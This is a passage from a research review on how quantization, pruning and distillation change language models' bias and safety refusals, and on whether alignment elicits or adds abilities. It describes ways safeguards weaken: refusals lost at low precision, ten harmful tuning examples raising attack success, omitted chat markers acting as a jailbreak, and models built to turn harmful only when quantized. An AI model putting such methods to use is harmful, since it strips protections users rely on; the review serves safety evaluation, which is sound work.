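
Later papers often give the result as a range, such as Rath and Maliakkal's statement that 5 to 13.6% of answers flip. In the original paper, 5% is a round figure for what counts as a significant number of flips, and 13.6% is the highest value in one comparison. The full results vary more widely, from 2–4% on a trivia test to 12–30% on GSM8K, where the model writes out its working and an early change can affect every later step.

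In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) made five quantized versions of each of ten models and tested them on 13 datasets. On FMT10K, a set of five-turn conversations, up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased in cases where the overall bias score had not changed significantly. On two multiple-choice datasets, 13 to 14% of responses flipped.

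The multiple-choice figures are more reliable than the 21% for FMT10K, where Llama Guard decided which replies were biased. On some of the open-ended datasets, only 40 to 55% of the changes it flagged were real, so the 21% may be too high. An early difference in a five-turn conversation can also change everything the model writes afterwards.

Rath and Maliakkal compare Hua and colleagues' 21% with their own finding that heavy pruning made 47 to 59% of previously unbiased items biased, and conclude that pruning is the greater risk. But the two figures measure different things. Rath and Maliakkal count only items that started unbiased, and they count an item as biased if at least one of five attempts gives a stereotyped answer. Hua and colleagues use a single attempt and count changes in both directions.

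The parent model's uncertainty predicts flips well. When a parent spread its probability fairly evenly over the options, 10 to 20% of its responses changed after quantization, compared with under 2% on most datasets when it was confident. When Hua and colleagues tuned models to be less certain before quantizing them, the number of flips rose. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a similar result by Proskurina and colleagues, who found that 4-bit GPTQ reduced confidence most where the parent was already unsure. Many flips therefore occur on questions where the parent gave competing options similar probabilities, so sampling the parent repeatedly would also sometimes produce different answers.

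Significant changes in overall bias scores were much less common with more bits, occurring in about 2% of cases with 8-bit rounding and 9 to 13% with the 4-bit methods. GPTQ (9%) and AWQ (11%) were only slightly better than simple 4-bit rounding (12%). The evidence on model size is mixed. Dutta and colleagues found fewer flips in larger models, but Hua and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters.

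A stable average can also hide opposite changes for different groups. Across the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased responses about short people fell by 10.3% and those about men rose by 7%. The paper's introduction gives a wider range, from −14% to +18.6%, "within the same model". In its detailed results, however, the first figure comes from a version of Qwen2.5-14B and the second from a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Both figures are also the extremes of many comparisons. Averaged over all models, the changes for these two groups were −1.1% and +1.6%.

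### Large losses of refusals at 4 bits

Developers often check a quantized model's quality first and test its safety only if something looks wrong. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether this shortcut is safe, using two Llama 3.2 models (1B and 3B), two Qwen2.5 models (1.5B and 7B), Mistral-7B and Phi-2. The study includes several versions of each model in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, at roughly 2 to 8 bits per weight. Eleven more versions use AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits.

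The quality tests include BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer's meaning matches a reference answer. The safety tests cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, common falsehoods and social bias, with 468 prompts per version.

Kadadekar calls a version a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusals fell by at least 10. Nine of the 45 quantized versions met this definition and a tenth narrowly missed it:

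| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |
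| Mistral-7B (near miss) | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |

However, no GGUF version with 4 or more bits was a hidden danger. Refusals, as counted by a judge model, changed by less than 3 points in all of these versions, although one 4-bit version failed the study's wider safety checks. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both quality and refusals, so a quality test would have caught them. By elimination, Qwen2.5-7B was the only model whose AWQ and GPTQ versions passed.

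Kadadekar also correlated three quality scores with the safety scores within each model. All 36 pairings had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. If the signs were random, only about one of the 36 would have the same sign in all six models. The result therefore looks like noise, and most of the small changes in the GGUF versions are probably noise too. Even so, a quality score with no stable relation to safety cannot replace a safety test.

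The largest losses of refusals should be treated with more caution, because something besides precision may have changed. Rounding should not raise a model's BERTScore by 8 points. The GGUF models ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ models ran in two other libraries, and the baselines appear to come from the GGUF series. If the programs formatted prompts differently, that alone could have removed refusals. Hua and colleagues cite evidence that leaving out a model's usual chat markers works as a kind of jailbreak. Phi-2's 55-point loss is also suspicious, because Microsoft released the model without tuning it on human preferences. Such a model would not be expected to refuse that often unless the prompt format had encouraged it.

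A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 labels and put each of the ten versions in the same category as the first judge had. Labelling errors are therefore unlikely to explain the losses, but a difference in prompts still could, because both judges read the same answers. Measurements inside the models don't explain the losses. The direction in the activations that separates refusal from compliance hardly moved in any AWQ or GPTQ version, and none of four internal measures distinguished the dangerous versions from the others. Running the 16-bit originals in the same libraries with the same prompts would show how much of the loss comes from rounding.

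### Smaller changes in other studies

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, sent 100 harmful requests to six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Their 4-bit format, NF4, spaces its quantization levels to fit the typical distribution of model weights and needs no calibration data. They report how many answers switched between refusal and compliance and how many of those switches were lost refusals, so the rest must be refusals gained.

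| Per 100 harmful requests | Lost at 8 bits | Gained at 8 bits | Lost at 4 bits | Gained at 4 bits | Net change at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 10 | 5 | 16 | +11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8 | 4 | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that compression "systematically degrades guardrails", but judging by their numbers, the 4-bit models refused slightly more requests on average than their parents. Cases where a compressed model answered a request its parent refused could still matter, since refusing a different request does not undo the harm. The study's detector counts any answer containing a word such as "illegal" or "harmful" as a refusal, so it would misclassify an answer that complies but includes such a word in a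 warning. Some of the apparent changes between refusing and complying may therefore be only changes in wording.

The results differ most from Kadadekar's for Llama-3.2-1B. Its refusal rate fell by 62 to 68 points with AWQ and GPTQ, but with NF4 it lost only 5 refusals per 100 and gained more than that. The two studies used different requests and different 4-bit methods. The methods seem unlikely to explain such a large gap, because AWQ and GPTQ did no worse than simple rounding in the bias tests.

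In UniComp, von Rad and colleagues found that GPTQ reduced the combined safety score to 84% of the parent's for Llama-3.1-8B and 87% for Qwen2.5-7B. The scores were 98% and 93% of the parent's with AWQ, and 102% and 96% with SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method that also rounds activations. GPTQ therefore did more damage than AWQ, whereas the two did about the same amount in Kadadekar's tests. But the combined score also counts jailbreaks and needless refusals, so a drop in it need not mean that the model refuses fewer plain harmful requests.

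Qwen2.5-7B is the only model that all three studies tested at 4 bits. Its AWQ and GPTQ versions passed Kadadekar's checks, and its NF4 version gained as many refusals as it lost. In UniComp, however, GPTQ lowered the model's combined safety score. The studies disagree most about the smallest Llama. An operator can't resolve that disagreement from the format's name and has to test the actual file in the software that will run it.

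### Q-resafe: tuning the quantized model toward its parent

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, repair a model after quantization. Their method has four steps:

1. The parent and the quantized model answer the same prompts. The parent's answer becomes the preferred one in each pair and the quantized model's answer the rejected one.
2. Every weight gets a score, the size of the weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss. A weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.03, and so outranks a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02, which scores 0.01.
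3. DPO trains the model on the pairs but changes only the highest-scoring weights. The scores are updated every 1,000 steps.
4. The correction is rounded to the low-precision format and added to the quantized weights.

In symbols, the repaired weights are

Q = Q₀ + Quant(M ⊙ AB)

where Q₀ holds the quantized weights, AB is a LoRA correction, and M is 1 for the weights that may change and 0 for the rest.

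The table gives attack success rates for quantized versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The 16-bit parent's rate was 0.3%. LLM-QAT and QLoRA train the model as part of quantization, and here the training data was ordinary conversations.

| Precision | AWQ | LLM-QAT | QLoRA | Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 10.5% | 15.1% | 41.7% | 1.6% |
| 4-bit | 17.4% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| 3-bit | 29.5% | 25.4% | 67.3% | 5.9% |
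| 2-bit | 38.6% | 36.9% | 82.0% | 12.4% |

The extra training is a better explanation for QLoRA's weakness than rounding, which cannot be the main cause because the 8-bit and 4-bit versions are almost equally unsafe. The choice of data matters even more. When Chen and colleagues replaced the ordinary conversations with ten harmful examples, the 4-bit attack success rate rose to between 71% and 85% for the three methods that train on such data. Using a calibration set from an unknown source is therefore a serious risk.

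The repair took 1.2 GPU-hours. Plain DPO on the same kind of pairs took 3.8 to 9.6 hours and gave practically the same safety, so choosing which weights to change saves time but does not make the model safer. The choice is also not very selective, since the method may change 60% of the weights by default. Cutting this to 20% left an attack success rate of 13.9%. The term "safety-critical weights" is also doubtful, because the scores were based on ordinary conversations. The repair may work simply by making the model more like its parent in general.

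At 1.8% against 0.3%, the repaired 4-bit model remains less safe than its parent. A variant of the method does no training. It keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounds the others. Chen and colleagues tested it with an attack that varies the sampling settings, which makes even the parent comply more often. These are averages over six settings:

| Attack success rate | 16-bit parent | AWQ, 4-bit | Q-resafe, 4-bit | Q-resafe, 8-bit |
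|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24.6% | 36.4% | 25.0% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 9.7% | 15.9% | 10.3% | 9.9% |

The 8-bit Llama is the only version that scores better than its parent. Nothing in this variant trains the model to refuse, and the 8-bit Gemma shows no gain, so the 2-point lead is most likely due to chance. The variant may also save little memory. If it keeps the default 60% of weights at 16 bits and stores the rest at 4, it averages 11.2 bits per weight.

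### Q-realign: restoring refusals while quantizing

Further training on an operator's own data can weaken a safety-tuned model's refusals, even if the data are harmless. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the quantization step, which is needed anyway, to repair the model.

They first train a small linear classifier, or probe, for each layer of the original aligned model. From the layer's activations h, it computes a score w·h + b that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Then they quantize the further-trained model layer by layer with OmniQuant, a method that learns how to scale the activations and where to cut off extreme weights. The loss depends on the kind of request:

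- for a harmless request, ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖², where Ŵ and ĥ are the quantized weights and activations
- for a harmful request, λ ln(1 + e^−(w·ĥ + b)), where λ sets the weight of the safety term

The first part keeps the layer's output close to what it was. The second moves harmful requests back to the side of the boundary where the aligned model had placed them. With λ at 1, a harmful request with a probe score of −1 has a loss of 1.31, and one with a score of 2 has a loss of 0.13. Training needs only the harmful requests, without model answers to them.

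In the main experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, mixed with different shares of harmful examples. The harmful score is the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Harmful examples in the training data | Harmful score, 16-bit model after training | Harmful score, Q-realign at 8 bits | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 5% | 40.4 | 7.9 | −0.7 |
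| 10% | 44.2 | 8.7 | −0.5 |
| 20% | 51.0 | 11.0 | −0.6 |

With 10% harmful examples, the harmful score fell from 67.1 to 4.0 for Gemma-2-9B and from 60.4 to 5.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, while their MMLU scores dropped by 2.3 and 1.5 points. Repairing a 7B model took 1.4 hours and 7 gigabytes of memory on an A6000 graphics card, or about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090. The further training had taken 14.5 hours. The probes add about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and the operator can reuse them for other models trained from the same original.

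Q-realign therefore leaves a model safer than its full-precision parent, if "parent" means the further-trained model that went into quantization. That parent had lost much of its safety tuning, and the gain probably comes from the added safety loss term rather than the lower precision. The main results do not include the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, which complied with only 0.3% of harmful requests in the *Q-resafe* tests and so left almost no room for improvement. Scores of 8 to 11 after training with harmful examples suggest that the repair is incomplete. The main results also leave out harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. A method that separates harmful requests from harmless ones could easily put some of these on the harmful side, and MMLU would not detect it.

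## Whether light alignment teaches abilities or brings them out

Alignment explains most of the leads that compressed models have over their parents, but how it changes a model is less clear. Bercovich and colleagues aligned Nemotron-49B with 25 million tokens, which raised its chat scores but left its MMLU score unchanged. Reinforcement learning improved gpt-oss-puzzle-88B at following precise instructions and at short-answer mathematics, but not at reasoning over long documents. Bolt improved at tool use but still recalled fewer facts than its parent. None of the three clearly gained factual knowledge.

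### Three explanations for a lead

An aligned model may outscore its parent because alignment elicits an ability that the parent also has but seldom uses. The Llama model that miscounted the letters in "strawberry" could presumably already list them, and tuning made it do so. The new data or rewards may instead add an ability the parent lacks, such as a solution method from a stronger teacher. The answers may also be no better, with a judge preferring their style or length.

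| Explanation | Parent after the same alignment | Knowledge tests | Many attempts at checkable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Gains, unless earlier tuning already brought the ability out | Little change | Parent catches up |
| New ability | Gains, given the same data and rewards | Rise if the data contain new facts | Aligned model solves problems the parent never solves |
| Style and length | Gains on judged tests | No change | No difference |

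All three explanations predict that the parent would gain from the same alignment. Aligning both models the same way and comparing them can therefore separate the effect of alignment from that of compression, but it can't show how alignment works. An unchanged MMLU score is also limited evidence, because it only suggests that the model didn't learn new facts. The most informative test is to have the models repeatedly attempt problems with checkable answers.

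When longer reasoning produces more correct answers, as it seems to in gpt-oss-puzzle-88B, the added length is a form of elicitation. It is a matter of style only when a judge prefers longer answers for their length alone.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known argument that alignment brings out existing abilities is in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style or format to use with users. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough to align it.

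"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama base model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, or 3% of the token budget for Nemotron-49B. On 300 test prompts, people rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4 in 43% of cases. It also did better than the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples from another dataset. The tuned model could hold a coherent conversation over several turns without any training dialogues, and adding 30 dialogue examples improved this dramatically.

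These results are good evidence about chat, but style can affect human preference. The safety results were weaker. The training set included 13 examples of full or partial refusals, and the model answered only 6 of 10 malicious test prompts safely. Ten prompts are too few for a precise rate, but the small dataset evidently improved helpfulness more than it improved refusals.

Later critics, including Raghavendra and colleagues and Lambert, pointed out that scores on many tasks keep rising as developers add tuning data. NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* reports the same for code, where performance improved without a plateau as the number of examples grew from 25,000 to 736,000. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also argues that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier work on chat suggested.

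Part of this disagreement comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "abilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length in bits:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is a task, δ a target score, θ the model's weights, and P a program that can use those weights. The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or extra weights it needs, in compressed form. Under the hypothesis, a short program is enough to reach the target score on many difficult tasks once a pretrained model is available.

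A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the base model Olmo3-32B's score on GSM8K from below 30% to 72.2%. A program that small is far too short to contain both English and arithmetic, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the model's weights. A program of roughly 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and even the longest programs did not do much better.

The same experiments don't rule out the critics' view. The best score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get from the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4%, and this took a program of about 6 gigabytes. The post-trained version reached 82.8% with almost no program. They see this mainly as post-training making existing ability easier to reach, but the gap is large enough that post-training may also have added ability. The test can't show whether it did, because an undiscovered program might get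 a higher score from the pretrained model, and SmolLM3's post-training data included the GSM8K training problems.

The hypothesis therefore explains format and much of ordinary problem solving well. It is much less certain for the last 10 or 20 points on a reasoning benchmark, where a compressed model's lead over its parent often lies.

### Pass@k and what reinforcement learning widens

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose a test has two problems. The original model solves each on 10% of attempts, while a tuned model solves one on 90% of attempts and never solves the other.

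| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 57% | 97% |
| Tuned model | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The tuning made one existing ability more reliable and destroyed another. With one attempt, the tuned model looks more than four times as good as the original, but it still can't solve one problem even with 32 attempts. The original model solves nearly everything in 32 attempts, since its chance of solving a given problem at least once is 1 − 0.9³², or about 0.97.

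Researchers estimate pass@k by drawing n answers, counting the c correct ones, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The table shows results for the base model Qwen2.5-7B as it trains on competition mathematics.

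| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Single-attempt scores (pass@1) rose steeply, but the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. On new problems, the last 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. The test used 821 new problems, so the total fall of 5.2 points in pass@256 is probably real. The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics with images. In one comparison on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

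With 256 attempts at a problem, a model may reach the right number through a wrong argument. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Their claim that all of the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model is harder to accept, because it rests partly on the probability the base model assigns to the trained model's answers, which they checked on only two problems.

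By contrast, the 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it was trained from, at every value of k. The best explanation is that distillation taught the R1 students new abilities.

### Replies that found new abilities

Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would change the result. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that their prolonged training method, ProRL, did enlarge the set of problems a model could solve. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied whether a model learns to combine skills it already has, using a puzzle in which it must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than in training and with new expression structures, a kind of skill reuse that pass@k alone doesn't reveal.

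The evidence on combining skills conflicts, though. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills usually solved more than 69% of problems that needed one skill, but generally failed when a problem needed two together. Their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that called for a new strategy. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems solved 69% of chains of three, compared with 40% when trained on single problems.

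*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests how these results may fit together. When supervised examples included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. When the examples included no chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part. Reinforcement learning seems much better at extending an approach the model sometimes uses than at introducing a new one. This is not settled, because an earlier study found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine separate skills.

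Training may be more likely to teach new abilities when a model uses tools, because the model can use the result of one search to decide on the next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions that require searches, and gave each version 64 attempts at every test question.

| Solved at least once, out of 100 | Original | After supervised tuning | After reinforcement learning | Gained / lost by reinforcement learning |
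|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 / 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 / 1 |
| Two linked searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 / 1 |

Five gains against one loss on linked searches is thin evidence for the paper's conclusion that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do on them. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. Independent searches produced the same split, so the table gives little support to the idea that linked searches are special. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a question, since a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts fails 64 in a row 27% of the time. The contrast with supervised tuning on linked searches is more convincing, because reinforcement learning solved nine questions that supervised tuning missed, while supervised tuning solved only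 one that reinforcement learning missed.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The method adds teacher guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit, then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the teacher introduced. The models' ability to solve more problems within 256 attempts may therefore come from the teacher, as in distillation.

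### Results from October 2026

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the reasoning models from which their developers had started reinforcement learning. Every answer has a token limit, and an unfinished answer scores zero, so a model can gain simply by finishing in time. Yang splits each change in pass@1 into three parts:

change = finishing + reliability + reach

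Reliability means that the model's finished answers are correct more often. Reach is the gain on problems where the starting model finished eight answers and got all of them wrong, minus the loss on the reverse cases. Leaving reach aside, suppose training raises the share of finished answers from 60% to 90%, and accuracy on finished answers from 70% to 72%. The score rises from 42.0 to 64.8. Finishing more answers accounts for 21.6 points of the gain (0.30 × 72), and reliability accounts for 1.2 points (0.60 × 2).

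At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. When Yang gave the starting models 64,000 tokens instead of 4,000, their score on the problems where training had helped rose from 44% to 80%, above the trained models' 68%. Where the starting model already had enough tokens, the gain was mostly in reliability, about 3 points on physics. Reach, the ability to solve problems the starting model could not, averaged 0.3 points there and never exceeded 2.1 on any of four test sets. The trained models solved 144 physics problems that the starting models did not, but only 3.5% of these held up when Yang resampled or read the answers.

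The 20 models include ProRL v2, which came from a later version of the prolonged training. At its own token limit, its whole gain on physics came from finishing more of its answers. This makes a large expansion of abilities look less likely, though it doesn't refute the original ProRL claim, which concerned a different model and measure. All 20 models also started from parents that already reasoned at length, which makes them closer to gpt-oss-120B than to a plain base model.

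Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the tokens responsible for the gain from reinforcement learning, which raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, recovering roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" alone raised its score to 13.2%.

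The opening word is a clear case of elicitation, because one ordinary word can't contain any mathematics. The 4% result is less clear, because in answers of about 6,200 tokens it amounts to some 250 substitutions, and the trained model supplied all of them. When the base model's first choice filled those positions after the same opening, the score was only 14.7%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also found that the mixed system solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model. Most of the accuracy gain is therefore possible without the loss of variety that usually comes with it.

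The evidence suggests that short reinforcement learning without a stronger teacher mainly elicits abilities a model already has, with small additions at the edge of what it can do. This evidence is indirect for the compressed models, because NVIDIA's published scores for them are based on single attempts. Anyone with enough computing power could draw 64 or more answers per problem from gpt-oss-120B and its compressed child, gpt-oss-puzzle-88B, at similar answer lengths, and check whether the child solves any problems that the parent never does. Nemotron-49B's main result is a judged chat score, which has no right answers to count, so human raters would have to separate elicited ability from style.

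### Llama-Nemotron Ultra and a stronger teacher

Llama-Nemotron Ultra is a 253-billion-parameter model compressed from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. After extra pretraining, it already scored higher than its parent in mathematics. NVIDIA then trained it heavily in reasoning, aiming to surpass its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which makes it a useful contrast.

NVIDIA began with supervised tuning on 33 million examples, about 3.9 million of which contain written-out reasoning, most of it from R1. For mathematics, R1 attempted each problem 16 times, and NVIDIA kept only solutions that reached the expected answer. The tuning was unstable, and the engineers had to restart it with a reset optimizer after the first pass through the data.

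Reinforcement learning followed, mainly on science questions. The model worked through batches of 72 questions, writing 16 answers to each, and a Llama model judged whether each answer matched the known one. NVIDIA dropped questions that its smaller 49B model already solved at least three-quarters of the time, and ordered the rest from easier to harder. This took about 140,000 H100-hours, or ten days on 576 chips. Training ended with two short runs on instruction following and human preferences.

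| | Parent (405B) | After supervised tuning | Final model | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 43.4 | 66.4 | 76.0 | 71.5 |
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 20.0 | 74.6 | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| AIME25 | 0.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | not given | 60.6 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 89.2 | 83.2 | 88.9 | 88.8 |
| Arena Hard (judged chat) | 66.2 | not given | 87.0 | 92.0 |

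Supervised tuning produced most of the improvement over the parent, including 23 points on GPQA-Diamond. It also lowered the IFEval score by 6 points, which later training restored. The final stages added 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, raising the model's score above R1's.

The 4.5-point lead on GPQA-Diamond is the only sizeable one. The benchmark has 198 questions, so with one answer per question, a paired comparison would need a lead of about 6 points to be statistically significant. NVIDIA reduced the noise by averaging up to 16 answers per question, but it also chose among saved versions of the model partly by their benchmark scores, which could inflate the results. On AIME, the leads are less than one problem out of 30. The final model trails R1 on Arena Hard and, slightly, on MATH-500, another set of competition problems, where it scores 97.0 against 97.3.

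*Llama-Nemotron* argues that distillation limits a student to its teacher's level and that reinforcement learning lets it go further. That is reasonable for single-attempt scores (pass@1), but a student could exceed its teacher's score without solving any new problems, by solving the same ones more reliably. The table has no pass@k results, which would help distinguish new ability from greater reliability. The supervised stage is the more likely source of new ability because it brought in another model's reasoning, while the reinforcement learning may have mostly improved reliability.

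Like the extra pretraining, Ultra's training does not depend on compression, and the 405B parent would probably have gained at least as much from it. This training also has little in common with the light alignment of Nemotron-49B. Ultra needed a strong teacher and a great deal of data to pass its parent by a wide margin on hard reasoning, whereas 25 million tokens were enough for chat.

### Scores that understate ability

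If much of alignment is elicitation, a model's score depends on how well its last round of tuning suited the test. In an extreme example, the same Ultra weights score 80.8 on AIME24 when a line in the system prompt turns reasoning on and 20.0 when it turns reasoning off.

NVIDIA started reinforcement learning on Ultra from an earlier supervised-tuning version, even though it had saved others with higher scores, because the final result was better. A team that always keeps the highest-scoring version could discard one that would do better after further training. Similarly, a parent's published score is only a lower limit on what it can do, and a child's lead over that score may disappear if the parent is given a better prompt.

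A compressed model that fails at a harmful task in testing may succeed after tuning on a few hundred examples, or after a change of prompt. A tester who wants to know what the weights make possible therefore has to try tuning them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to find how much shorter the program for an unsafe task becomes once someone has the released weights.

### Helpfulness, capability and safety on benchmarks

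Developers often treat capability and helpfulness alignment as separate stages, but tuning for helpfulness can also raise scores on capability benchmarks. When NVIDIA tuned its 49B reasoning model on human preferences, its Arena Hard score rose from 69.1 to 88.1, and its scores on every other benchmark NVIDIA used except IFEval also improved. Neither the prompts nor the reward model targeted mathematics, code or science, so NVIDIA suspects that the model learned to make better use of abilities it already had. Helpfulness is also not a single quantity, since NVIDIA found that tuning for IFEval could lower Arena Hard scores and vice versa.

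Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured this overlap across models. They combined scores on tests such as MMLU and GSM8K into a single capability score, using the direction along which the models' scores vary most. They then ranked 26 chat models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores meaning safer behaviour, and computed the correlation between the rankings.

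| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users) | 0.62 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Resisting jailbreaks by an attacking model | −0.43 |
| Avoiding sycophancy (echoing the user's view) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

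Ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.68 on average, so by this measure MT-Bench and TruthfulQA are capability tests. Ren and colleagues call presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". Their result also weakens the Puzzle paper's evidence on safety, because TruthfulQA was the closest it had to a safety test. The negative correlations for jailbreaks are too small to establish with 26 models, but they give no reason to expect a more capable or more helpful model to resist attacks better.

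Defenders of alignment research answer that capability differs from "aimability", because a model can be good at many things and still be hard to direct towards the right one. They also argue that a model's abilities may carry over to new situations while its goals do not, which would make alignment a distinct problem even if capability and alignment scores rise together today. Ren and colleagues reply that, if so, current preference benchmarks fail to measure the part of alignment that matters, a position compatible with the defenders' view.

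A stronger objection is that a correlation across 26 different models is weak evidence of how one change affects one model. For example, REINFORCE improved an uncompressed Llama model's chat scores but barely moved its MMLU score. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant would help, but doubt that researchers will keep to that rule once a benchmark becomes popular. Comparing a child model with its parent on each request comes close to following the rule.

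A gain in helpfulness is therefore weak evidence that a compressed model has become either more or less safe. Tuning may largely bring out refusals that the model could already produce, since 1,000 examples restored them in the R1 students with little loss of reasoning ability. But a short round of tuning can also suppress refusals, as ten harmful examples did in Chen and colleagues' quantization tests.

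## How to check that safety survived compression

Chat and capability scores can't show whether a compressed model still refuses harmful requests, so a developer has to send it such requests and compare its answers with the parent's. The test also has to avoid the flaws of some published comparisons, which used different software for the two models, an untuned baseline, too few prompts, or a grader that miscounted refusals.

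### Testing the model that will run

Safety tests should use the exact file that will be deployed, at its final precision, with the same serving software, system prompt, chat markers and sampling settings that users will get. Testers should run the 16-bit parent in the same software. Otherwise, a difference between serving programs can look like an effect of rounding, as may have happened with Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions. Testing only the full-precision model is not enough, because a developer can deliberately build a model that becomes harmful only when quantized.

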